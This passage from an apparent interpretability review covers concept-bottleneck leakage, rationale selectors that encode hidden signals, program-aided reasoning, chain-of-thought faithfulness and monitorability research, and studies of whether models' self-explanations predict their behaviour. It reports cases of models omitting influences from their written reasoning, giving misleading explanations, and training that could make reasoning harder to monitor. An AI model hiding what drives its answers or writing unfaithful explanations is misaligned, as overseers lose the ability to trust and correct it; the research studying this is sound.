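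The last row comes from a network that predicts the concepts one after another, using its earlier answers. Once it has predicted fur, for example, it can lower the probability it gives to scales. This nearly closed the accuracy gap with the joint models. But the yes-or-no models also trained for longer and had a more flexible f than the models that used scores, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of replacing scores with yes-or-no answers.

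Researchers disagree about whether yes-or-no concepts end leakage. Parisini and colleagues treat them as free of leakage by definition, provided that training is independent. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can describe the input in surprising detail. Twenty such answers can form more than a million patterns. Both positions seem right, but about different cases. f might learn a code hidden in the network's answers if it learns from those answers, but it can't if it learns only from true concepts.

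### Is some leakage worth having?

The bird collection has 112 concepts, and a real project may have far fewer. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. A model without leakage could not use any trace of the spread in the picture. A leaky model might encode that trace in the score for grade, so a doctor who corrected the grade would unknowingly change the model's information about the spread.

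A side channel keeps the extra information separate by giving f some unnamed quantities alongside the concepts. Koh and colleagues warned that nobody could then cleanly correct a concept, because the side channel might carry it too. In Havasi and colleagues' version, which adds 100 unnamed yes-or-no quantities for birds, corrections still worked well. A user can also switch the channel off and see what the named concepts predict without it. The researchers use this to estimate how complete the concepts are:

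completeness = I(label; concepts) / I(label; concepts and input)

A value of 1 means the picture contains no useful information about the label beyond what the concepts provide. Gao and colleagues describe a similar channel in a language model, with extra training to remove the named concepts from that channel.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) goes further and argues that models with incomplete concepts need leakage. With only 22 of the bird concepts, an independently trained model named the right species 47.6 per cent of the time. A model with the same concepts and 500 unnamed units reached 73.3 per cent, and predicted the concepts almost equally well. To keep that model's concepts correctable, Espinosa Zarlenga added a third loss, which measures the label error when the true concepts replace the predicted ones. Without that loss, corrections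 to a similar model had almost no effect.

He also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in the two models, about as many as in two models that differed only in their random starting numbers. The leaky model therefore seems to use the named concepts much as the other one does, but the comparison doesn't measure the combined effect of the 500 small weights, which can easily outweigh five large ones. The gap in accuracy suggests that this effect is large. On at least a quarter of the pictures, the leaky model was right where the other was wrong, and a reader can't tell from the 22 concepts alone which pictures those are.

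Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with incomplete concepts, no model can fully explain its predictions. That seems to confuse the prediction with the truth. Incomplete concepts can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, but in a model without leakage they do account for the model's prediction, even when it is wrong. A developer who mainly wants accuracy and the ability to make corrections could still reasonably choose the leaky model, but someone who owes a patient the reason for a decision could not.

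### Concepts proposed by a language model

Labelling concepts by hand is slow and expensive. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual alternative, in which a language model proposes phrases that might distinguish the classes, such as "the object is orange" or "the object is round". A vision-language model, which has learned to relate pictures to text, then scores each phrase for each picture. CLIP, a widely used one, turns the phrase and the picture into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Other systems ask the model whether the phrase is true of the picture.

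This changes what a concept score means. In the knee data, "bone spur" stands for a radiologist's judgement of that X-ray. A CLIP score for "the object is orange" measures how well CLIP matches the picture to the phrase, and a picture of an unripe green orange might score quite high. Debole and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that such concepts can be substantially less accurate than those learned from expert labels, even when the final labels are as good or better, so high accuracy on the final label is no reason to trust the concept names.

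Their remedy is to have experts label the concepts in a small share of the pictures, then use a statistical method called a Gaussian process to estimate them for the others. Each estimate relies most on labelled pictures that the vision-language model represents as similar to the picture in question. With as little as 1 per cent of the data labelled, this predicted concepts more accurately than the vision-language model alone. The concepts then mean roughly what the experts meant, as long as the model's measure of similarity is sound.

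### Corrections in words

Automatically scored concepts are also hard to correct, because a system may score hundreds of phrases, many of them high at once, and a user can't tell which score to change. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the final weighted sum with a language model that receives the names of the detected concepts and chooses among a few likely labels. A user can then correct the language model in ordinary sentences.

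In one example, the system mistook a crested auklet, a small seabird, for a rhinoceros auklet after wrongly detecting black eyes and a black bill. It changed its answer when the user wrote that the eyes were white and the bill orange-red. It also changed its answer when the user mentioned a forward-curving feather on the head. An ordinary bottleneck could not have accepted that information because the feather was not among its concepts.

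On the bird photographs, this raised accuracy from 75.2 to 81.5 per cent, close to the 82.5 per cent of an opaque network. But f, which had been a weighted sum, is now a language model with 70 billion parameters. Nobody can recompute its choice, and the analysis it writes may not describe how it reached the answer. A third correction from He and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. The user told the system to compare all the concepts rather than rely on one or two, and the answer changed to the right one although the wrong concepts were still on the list. A user with a mistaken hunch might be able to change a correct answer to a wrong one in the same way.

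### What a reader can infer from the concepts

Even without leakage, nobody can follow how g computes its concept scores. Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps of the pixels that influenced each bird concept. In both independent and joint models, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs. The researchers caution that heat maps may be poorly suited to this task.

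But the way Koh and colleagues prepared the labels offers a simple explanation. To remove errors, they gave every bird of a species the same concepts, so if most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled all crows as having them. A network could then predict the concepts well by recognising the crow and producing the concepts assigned to crows. In that case, "black wings" would partly mean "this is a crow", and using it to explain why the network predicted a crow would be circular. The knee concepts don't have this problem, because radiologists judged each X-ray separately.

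Another experiment suggests that using concepts still reduces a model's reliance on some shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The opaque network was wrong on 62.7 per cent of the birds, and the bottleneck models were wrong on 48 to 50 per cent. Many species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wings" appears against several kinds of background in training.

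If f uses only yes-or-no answers and was trained on true concepts, a reader can infer that the label followed from the answers she sees, and she can work out what label other answers would have produced. She can't infer that the network detected black wings by examining the wings, since it might also report black wings for a crow with white wings. Most people would notice that mistake without knowing the species, but only someone who can read an X-ray would notice a mistake about a faint bone spur.

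## When does an answer really depend on the text or code that precedes it?

The final step of a concept bottleneck receives a list of named values. In other models, the final step receives words or code instead, such as a few phrases from a review, a caption or a short program. If it receives nothing else, the answer has to depend on something a person can read. But a language model that writes out its working before answering still receives the question as well, so it might have given the same answer without the working.

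### Letting a classifier see only a few words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a text classifier from two networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks out some of the words, known as the rationale. A predictor then makes the prediction from those words alone. The researchers trained the model on beer reviews whose writers had rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate. In one review with a top rating for appearance, the rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

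Nobody tells the selector which words to pick. Training minimises

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × breaks

where a break is any point at which the selection starts or stops. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ at twice λ₁. A six-word phrase from the middle of a review therefore adds 6λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 10λ₁ to the cost, while six scattered words add 6λ₁ + 12λ₂ = 30λ₁. This pushes the selector towards a few short phrases.

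To test the rationales, the researchers used 994 reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about. The model selected 14 per cent of the words when predicting the rating for appearance, and 96.3 per cent of those came from sentences about appearance. For a model based on attention, the figure was 80.6 per cent. Selecting words from the right sentences doesn't establish that the meaning of those words determined the rating.

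In this design, the selector reads the whole review, and the predictor receives only the words the selector picks. An unselected word can still affect the rating by changing which words are picked. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes the design's main attraction as a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction, but this is true only of the predictor.

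### How the choice of words can give away the answer

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example of this failure in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. Suppose the selector contains a hidden classifier that reads the whole review and decides whether it is positive. The selector then picks the first word of a positive review, or the first two words of a negative one, and the predictor only has to count the words it receives. This model is as accurate as the hidden classifier, but its rationales reveal nothing about why a review counts as positive.

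In a less obvious version, the selector makes its decision first, then picks the three most positive words or the three most negative ones accordingly. Most readers would find those rationales sensible. Such a code can arise without anyone designing it, because the two networks train together and training rewards any choice of words that helps the predictor get the right answer. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives the example of selecting a comma for one class and a full stop for the other.

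Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, seem to have found a real case. They trained Lei and colleagues' model on passages about the appearance of beer, with a penalty for selecting more than a fifth of the words. The model tended to select colours. One favourable passage mentioned a huge tan head and thick lacing, but the model selected only "dark-brown/black color". Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector was using some colours to signal a positive answer and others to signal a negative one, since most of these passages begin with the beer's colour. Drinkers may prefer some colours, so the selections alone don't prove this. But the model was right only 76.4 per cent of the time, against 82.3 per cent for a model that read everything, so the predictor was missing useful evidence.

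To fix this, they add a third network that tries to predict the rating from the words the selector left out. Training rewards the selector when this network fails. The table shows accuracy on another version of the beer task, where a model that read the whole passage was 87.1 per cent accurate.

| Training method | Using the selected words | Using the words left out |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' method | 81.4% | 74.6% |
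| The same, with a third network | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector predicts the rating first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with a third network | 85.3% | 73.6% |

In the third row, the predictor did almost as well with the selected words as with the whole passage, but it did nearly as well with only the words left out. Removing random words instead lowered the score further, to 83.1 per cent. The selector's output apparently conveyed its own decision rather than the evidence for it. Adding the third network made the selector include much more of the evidence.

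This doesn't rule out a code, though. Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector could include all the real evidence and still signal its decision through the first word or two. The predictor could then use the signal and ignore the evidence, even though the rationale would look better than before.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how stable rationales are by replacing single words in film reviews with near-synonyms, such as "narrative" for "story". Among the cases where the predicted label stayed the same, the rationale changed in 33.5 per cent for one model and 22.6 per cent for another. Graduate students who had studied machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about what they would get by guessing. An unstable rationale isn't necessarily a code, because several phrases may support the same label equally well, but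 someone who can't tell why the selector chose those words can't rule out a code.

### Networks assembled from named parts

A neural module network breaks a question into steps and builds a network to match. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, give the example "Is there a red shape above a circle?" A grammar program works out the structure of the question, and the system connects small networks, called modules, in the corresponding order:

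1. One module marks the red areas of the picture, and another marks the circles.
2. A module for "above" shifts the marks for the circles upwards.
3. A module for "and" keeps the areas that both sets of marks cover.
4. A final module answers yes if anything is left.

A person can see which areas of the picture are marked after each step. But the modules are trained only on the answers to whole questions, so nothing requires the "red" module to mark red areas. Andreas and colleagues also combined the modules' output with that of a second network, which receives the question but not the picture. This network can predict that a bear is brown, which helps when the picture is unclear, but it also means that the final answer may not depend on the modules.

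In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) found that the modules in these networks often don't do what their names suggest. One model had to decide whether the sentence "All the dogs are black" was true of some pictures. It was supposed to find the dogs, pick out the black ones and compare the two counts. It correctly answered "false", but the module for finding dogs had missed one, because it had merged finding the dogs with checking their colour.

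The researchers had experts mark the correct output of every module in 536 examples, then scored the modules from 0 to 1 on how well their outputs matched the experts' marks. Limits in the object detector capped the possible score at 0.89. A model with a flexible counting module gave the right answer 71.2 per cent of the time, but its modules scored only 0.11. The counting module had access to the picture, so it could find the objects without relying on the earlier modules.

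Replacing the original counter with a simpler one that couldn't see the objects raised the score to 0.28. Subramanian and colleagues then trained the finding and filtering modules on labelled objects. They also hid the rest of the sentence from each module, because a language network's internal description of "car" in "red car" may already include the colour. The score rose to 0.47, with 68.7 per cent of the answers right. That is a large improvement for a loss of 2.5 points in accuracy, but the score was still only about half the maximum. Some of the remaining gap came from ordinary mistakes, such as failing to recognise a safety pin, rather than from one module doing another's job.

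### Programs that an interpreter runs

An ordinary programming language doesn't have this problem, because its operations have fixed meanings. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had a language model turn word problems into short Python programs. An interpreter, the software that runs such programs, then executed each one to produce the answer.

One of their problems concerns a bakery that baked 200 loaves, sold 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and took back 6 unsold loaves from a grocery store. How many were left? A program for this could be:

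```
baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
```

The interpreter gives 74. Anyone can check this by hand, and can work out that the answer would have been 64 if the bakery had sold 49 loaves in the afternoon. Nobody can follow how the network translated the question into code, including how it decided to add the returned loaves. But a person can compare the last line of code with the question and see that adding them is right.

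This matters because the model mistranslated the problem when it solved it in prose. It wrote 200 − 132 − 6 = 62, which is correct arithmetic but the wrong calculation for the question. An interpreter given the same calculation would also have returned 62. Running the code prevents arithmetic errors, but a person still has to check that the model read the question correctly.

The program also doesn't have to contain any reasoning. A model that had worked out the answer internally could write just `answer = 74`, and the interpreter would output 74. A reader would see at once that this program explains nothing, but misleading names and comments are harder to spot. The interpreter ignores comments, and the choice of variable names doesn't affect the result, so a line labelled "returned loaves" could hold any number. A person checking the program should compare the values with the question and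 not rely on the labels.

Gao, Madaan and colleagues tested the method with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. On a standard set of school word problems, it solved 72.0 per cent by writing programs and 65.6 per cent by working in prose. When the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a much larger one, it solved 61.2 per cent with programs and 23.1 per cent in prose. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the prose steps were nearly the same for the small and large numbers, so the main problem was arithmetic. Language models have become far better at arithmetic since 2022, and the advantage in accuracy may well have shrunk, but the answer still depends just as completely on the program.

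Other systems translate problems into logic. According to *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), Faithful CoT (Lyu and colleagues, 2023) chooses a suitable language for each kind of problem, such as Python or the input language of a planning program. *Logic-LM* (2023) similarly uses a logic solver, and claims that the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful as long as the translation is correct. That condition seems unnecessary, because the solver's answer follows from the translation even when the translation is wrong, so the translation still accurately shows how the solver reached its answer.

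*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* gives an example of a translation that loses information. The premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*, and the question is whether Harry gained knowledge. The solver returns "uncertain" because the translation left out that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. A human reader would supply both facts without noticing, but anyone who reads the list of facts the solver received can see that they are missing.

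### Classifying a picture from its caption

A model can describe pictures in words, although pictures don't translate into arithmetic. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model write several captions for each picture. A program removed the names of the classes and related categories from the captions so that they couldn't state the answer. A separate network then learned to classify the pictures using only the captions.

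On the bird photographs from earlier sections, this model was right 76.9 per cent of the time, while a recent concept bottleneck model that used image features was right 84.3 per cent of the time. The first model also did worse on flowers, with 84.2 per cent against 99.2, but slightly better on food, with 93.7 against 92.6. These comparisons are rough because the models used different networks to process the pictures.

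Cagliyan and colleagues call their design leakage-free by construction. The captioning model stays fixed while the classifier learns, which removes the serious risk that the two will develop a code together, as a selector and predictor can. But the classifier might still respond to something in the captions that a reader would miss. If the captioning model tended to write "perched" for one species and "sitting" for another, the classifier could learn to tell them apart by the verb. The captioning model might also recognise a crow and describe what crows usually look like rather than what the image shows, as a concept bottleneck can.

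The researchers measured each phrase's influence by deleting it and recording how much the score for the correct class fell. Then, for the 20 classes that the model got wrong most often, they added the most influential phrase for the true class to every caption, whether or not it described the picture. Accuracy on birds rose from 41.7 to 55.5 per cent. This confirms that the classifier responds to the text, but it is weak evidence that people could correct the model, because the added phrase strongly hinted at the correct class. A fairer test would have people correct only the mistakes they could see in a caption, without knowing the class.

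### Working that the model can ignore

In ordinary chain of thought, the same language model writes the working and the answer. Early versions prompted the model with a few solved examples, each with a question, steps and an answer, and the model followed the pattern. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates each from all the text before it. For the answer, that text includes both the question and the working. The model may therefore calculate the answer from the question alone and write steps that lead to it.

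Changing the steps in a chain of thought may change the answer to some questions but not others, so the method only sometimes meets the test for an intrinsic method in Gao and colleagues' survey.

The results for Codex suggest that answers depend on the written steps more for some problems than for others. On the school word problems, it was right 19.7 per cent of the time when it answered immediately and 65.6 per cent when it wrote steps first, so writing something must have helped with most of the problems it solved. On problems that needed only one operation, it was right 93.1 per cent of the time without steps and 91.9 per cent with them, so it seldom needed the steps, even if they were correct.

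### Testing whether the text matters

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the text before it by altering that text. Suppose a model solves the bakery problem by writing that the bakery sold 93 + 39 = 132 loaves and had 200 − 132 + 6 = 74 left.

In one test, researchers cut the text short and have the model answer immediately. If it gives the same answer even with every step removed, it didn't need the text to reach that answer. It may still have used the text when it was available, just as someone who can add in her head may use a calculator.

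In another test, the researcher inserts an error by changing the written total from 132 to 142, then lets the model continue. A model that relies on the written total will answer 64. If the model still answers 74, it may have ignored the text, or it may have read the text and noticed the mistake. Reading what it writes next may help the researcher tell which happened.

A third test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is 62. When the hint changes the model's answer, the researcher checks whether the text before the answer mentions the hint. If that text gives only a calculation, it leaves out something that affected the answer.

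Two papers from 2023 established these methods. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues pushed models towards wrong options by arranging the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "A", or by having the user suggest an answer. The suggestions lowered accuracy more, by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence and usually gave plausible reasons for the wrong option. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut the reasoning short and inserted errors into it. The answers often changed on some tasks but rarely on others. Larger models depended less on the reasoning on most of the tasks. Replacing it with meaningless filler didn't preserve its benefits, so those benefits didn't come merely from the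 extra time to compute.

Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the hint test on two of these models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. That is much better than in 2023, when models almost never mentioned the hint, but a person who relied on the text would still have missed the hint in most cases.

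But a hint that states the answer takes no work to use, so a model has little need to write about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Models had to work out the answer from these hints, and their text almost always showed that they had used them. The low figures from the simpler test may therefore be weak evidence about problems that a model can't solve without writing.

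Researchers can also compare the text with the network's internal numbers. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) describes such a test on mathematical problems, some of which have no solution. A probe, a small classifier trained on the internal numbers, predicts whether a problem is solvable, and another language model classifies whether the written reasoning treats it as solvable. If the probe predicts that a problem is unsolvable but the written reasoning still works towards a solution, the text may have left something out. However, the probe is trained on whether each problem is actually solvable, as a proxy for what the model "believes". A probe can also find information that the network never uses, as Gao and colleagues' survey notes.

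None of these tests establishes whether a person who reads the text could predict how the model would answer a different question.

### Do hard problems keep the text informative?

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that hard problems can force a model to reason in writing. Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the model has layers, the model can't finish it in one pass. It has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does in long multiplication. Deleting the text for such a problem would remove part of the calculation.

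This is a good reason to expect more from the text on hard problems than on easy ones, and it fits both METR's results and the figures for Codex. But it shows only that the model needs to write something. The text could encode a result that its ordinary meaning doesn't convey, as leaky concept scores do. It could also set out a long calculation accurately but omit why the model chose it. And a problem that is hard for one model may be easy for its successor, which could then solve it without writing anything. Lanham and colleagues' results for larger models are consistent with that.

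Korbak and colleagues also warn that training could make the text less informative. Chains of thought are readable largely because language models first learn from text that people wrote. Later training often rewards only the final answer, which does not encourage the model to keep its working in plain language. If developers also reward working that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write acceptable text without changing how it reaches its answers. Some experimental designs pass lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of text, so people cannot read those steps.

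It is uncertain how quickly any of this will happen. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time had not made them much harder to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Researchers therefore need to repeat these tests on each new model, whereas an interpreter runs only the program it receives, whichever model wrote it.

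## Do a language model's own explanations help predict what it will do?

If a language model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) bases a counterfactual simulation test on such expectations, using related questions as the changed inputs. The test covers both the model's own chains of thought and its post-hoc explanations.

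In one case, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to find a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect this sensible explanation to apply to pork belly too, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly would not be hard to find.

To run this test on many explanations, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions. Online workers judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question, using general knowledge to fill gaps. The researchers dropped questions with no implied answer and calculated precision, the share of the remaining questions on which the implied answer matched the model's actual answer.

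On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4. Putting the explanation before or after the answer made no clear difference. When the researchers made models defend the answer the models had rejected, precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent, so the test can detect a bad explanation. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.02). The raters agreed with one another much more closely (about 0.38), so careless rating can't account for the weak correlation.

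But the study had no baseline without explanations. The models answered about 76 per cent of the original questions correctly, so an observer who simply answered the related questions correctly might have scored almost as well.

### Predictions with and without the explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They used seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and traffic dilemmas. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset. The cases in a pair differed in at most two facts, such as two heart patients who differed only in age. The cases were real records, except in the traffic dilemmas, so the test avoided nonsensical edits like some of Hase and Bansal's.

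The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each case, the model chose between two answers, such as whether or not a patient had heart disease, and explained its choice. Five other language models, none among the most capable at the time, served as observers. Each observer received one case, the model's answer to it and a second case. It then predicted the model's answer to the second case, once without the model's explanation of its first answer and once with it.

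Explanations helped observers predict all 18 models, raising average accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points depending on the model. The normalised gain, which is the share of observers' errors that the explanations removed, was 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. Very small models gave the least helpful explanations, but among the proprietary models, larger ones did no better than smaller ones. The kind of question mattered more than model size, with an average normalised gain of 42.8 per cent on diabetes and 6.0 per cent on traffic dilemmas.

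No explanation could have allowed perfect prediction, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated how well an observer would do by always predicting the more common answer. For Gemma 3 27B, the normalised gain would have been 91.0 per cent, compared with the 34.9 per cent they measured. For Qwen 3 32B, the figures were 77.8 and 35.6 per cent. Randomness therefore accounts for only part of the shortfall.

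People gained much less from explanations in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), in which 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions of the kind that Chen and colleagues used. Accuracy rose from 61.4 per cent without explanations to 63.4 per cent with them, a normalised gain of about 5 per cent. The difference is about 15 more correct predictions in 700 and may well be due to chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

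### When an explanation misleads

In one traffic dilemma from Mayne and colleagues' study, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. All five observers would expect it to continue with the genders swapped too. But when continuing would kill the four women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

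Both choices fit a preference for saving women, which the explanation didn't mention. The researchers took only one answer to each version, so the reversal could be random, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6 to 9 per cent for the leading proprietary models. Some of these errors may come from variation in the model's answers rather than from flaws in the explanation. If a model usually gives one answer but happens to give the other, even a perfect account of its usual reasoning would lead every observer to predict wrongly.

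In the income data, explanations misled observers more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had little effect. These results don't support the idea, which the traffic example might suggest, that models mainly hide social bias. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the facts most relevant to the task.

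Hong and Roth's volunteers also wrote down how they made their predictions, and their notes show how an explanation can mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer concluded from it that the model would consider police officers to be in danger, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Volunteers did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the next question. When the next question changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered, they often had to guess.

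### Does a model know more about itself than other models do?

An explanation might help an observer only because it points out facts that any competent model would consider. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain for the three strongest models in each family.

| Family | With its own explanations | With other families' explanations |
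|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations from other families did, even when those came from stronger models. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outsider lacks. But the advantage is small. Explanations from other families provided 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, so most of what helped the observers was not specific to the model they were predicting.

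The source of the remaining advantage is unclear. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may be able to inspect their own reasoning, or may have learned facts about their own behaviour during training. Similarly, a person who knows she is usually cautious can use that fact to explain a decision without remembering how she made it.

On a reading task, one model's chains of thought also helped predict other models' answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested three small models on questions about Wikipedia passages, with GPT-5 mini as the observer. Llama 3's chains of thought increased the share of its answers that the observer predicted exactly by 24.0 points. They also increased the share for the other two models by an average of 18.2 points.

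One chain of thought included the fact that a passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. Without the chain of thought, the observer had predicted that the model would give a founding date for the Eastern office, but after seeing it, the observer correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. That hint would help predict the answer of any model that read the passage carefully.

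Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for self-knowledge in another way and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about how Qwen's behaviour changes when someone edits its prompt, then did the same with data about Llama. A model with private access to its own workings should learn to predict itself better than the other model could, but neither did.

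This doesn't refute Mayne and colleagues' result, because the models were small and gave yes-or-no predictions instead of writing explanations. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that an earlier study found an advantage for the same two models on a narrower task. They suggest that a model may need more data to learn its general habits before any private knowledge can make a difference.

### Do the model's own words work better than a list of influences?

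Hong and Roth also used the reading task to compare a model's own explanations with ones computed by a separate program. The program altered parts of the passage, recorded how the answer changed, and ranked words and sentences by influence. A fixed template then turned the top result into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the sentence itself. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the share of exact predictions across the three models.

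| Explanation | Increase in exact predictions |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| Model's post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| Top-ranked evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 points |

Quoting the sentence that influenced the answer helped an observer predict the model's behavior more than the model's own after-the-fact justification did. Rewording this computed evidence into smoother prose removed most of the benefit, presumably because the observer no longer saw the exact sentence.

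Chains of thought had no such lead over post-hoc explanations on the general-knowledge questions in either Chen and colleagues' study or Hong and Roth's earlier one. In the reading task, the post-hoc explanations briefly justified one answer, while the chains of thought described the model's search through a passage that the next question was also about. The chains of thought may therefore have helped more because they covered more of the passage, rather than because they came before the answer.

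### Explaining unexpected behaviour

Medical records and reading questions contain a limited number of facts that could matter. Karvonen and colleagues studied cases where almost anything in a prompt could cause the model's behaviour. They sampled responses to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another model flag unexpected behaviour. That model then edited the prompts to find the cause.

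In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigators renamed the misleading "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", without changing what the code did, Gemma got the range wrong in only 1 of 30.

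To test explanations, the researchers gave an observer the conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The observer judged the claim with and without the model's explanation of its behaviour. Ordinary explanations from both Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B didn't help any of the five observers, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

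### Why the studies disagree

The tasks probably explain part of the difference between this result and Mayne and colleagues' gains, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. A patient's record lists perhaps ten facts, and the model can name the ones that matter. If its explanation mentions age and the next patient is younger, the observer knows that the model's answer may change. To explain its mistake in the code example, the model would have had to recognise that two variable names had misled it, and it probably would not have made the mistake if it had recognised this. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviours for being unexpected, so their test concentrates on the cases that are hardest to explain.

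Their false claims were also hard to reject, because each described an edit that the investigator had thought promising enough to try. An explanation that named a sensible but wrong cause could therefore support a false claim. Mayne and colleagues used whatever similar records were in the data, so many of their pairs must have differed in facts whose importance was easier to judge.

Hong and Roth found that results depended on how they altered a question, even when the explanations stayed the same. Volunteers' accuracy rose 6 points when the new question spelled out a relevant fact and fell 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written the question. Small wording changes, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds", raised accuracy by 2 points, but it started at 82 per cent, which left little room for improvement. Each kind of question had only 100 predictions, so none of these differences is reliable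 on its own.

The choice of observer mattered more. On the same kinds of questions, explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. Part of that contrast may come from the scoring, because the language models could decline to guess. On one set of questions, the weaker model was right only 40.5 per cent of the time without explanations, which is worse than random guessing. The explanations may have raised its score partly by making it more willing to answer. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, so its gains are poor evidence of what people would gain.

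Strong observers also have less to learn from explanations. Claude Opus 4.8 could often work out from a conversation alone which edit would change the model's behaviour, so an explanation could help only if it contained something Opus had missed. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that more capable observers might have predicted better without explanations, but might also have learned more from them. An explanation seems most likely to help when it names a fact that the observer wouldn't otherwise have known mattered, and the next case changes that fact.

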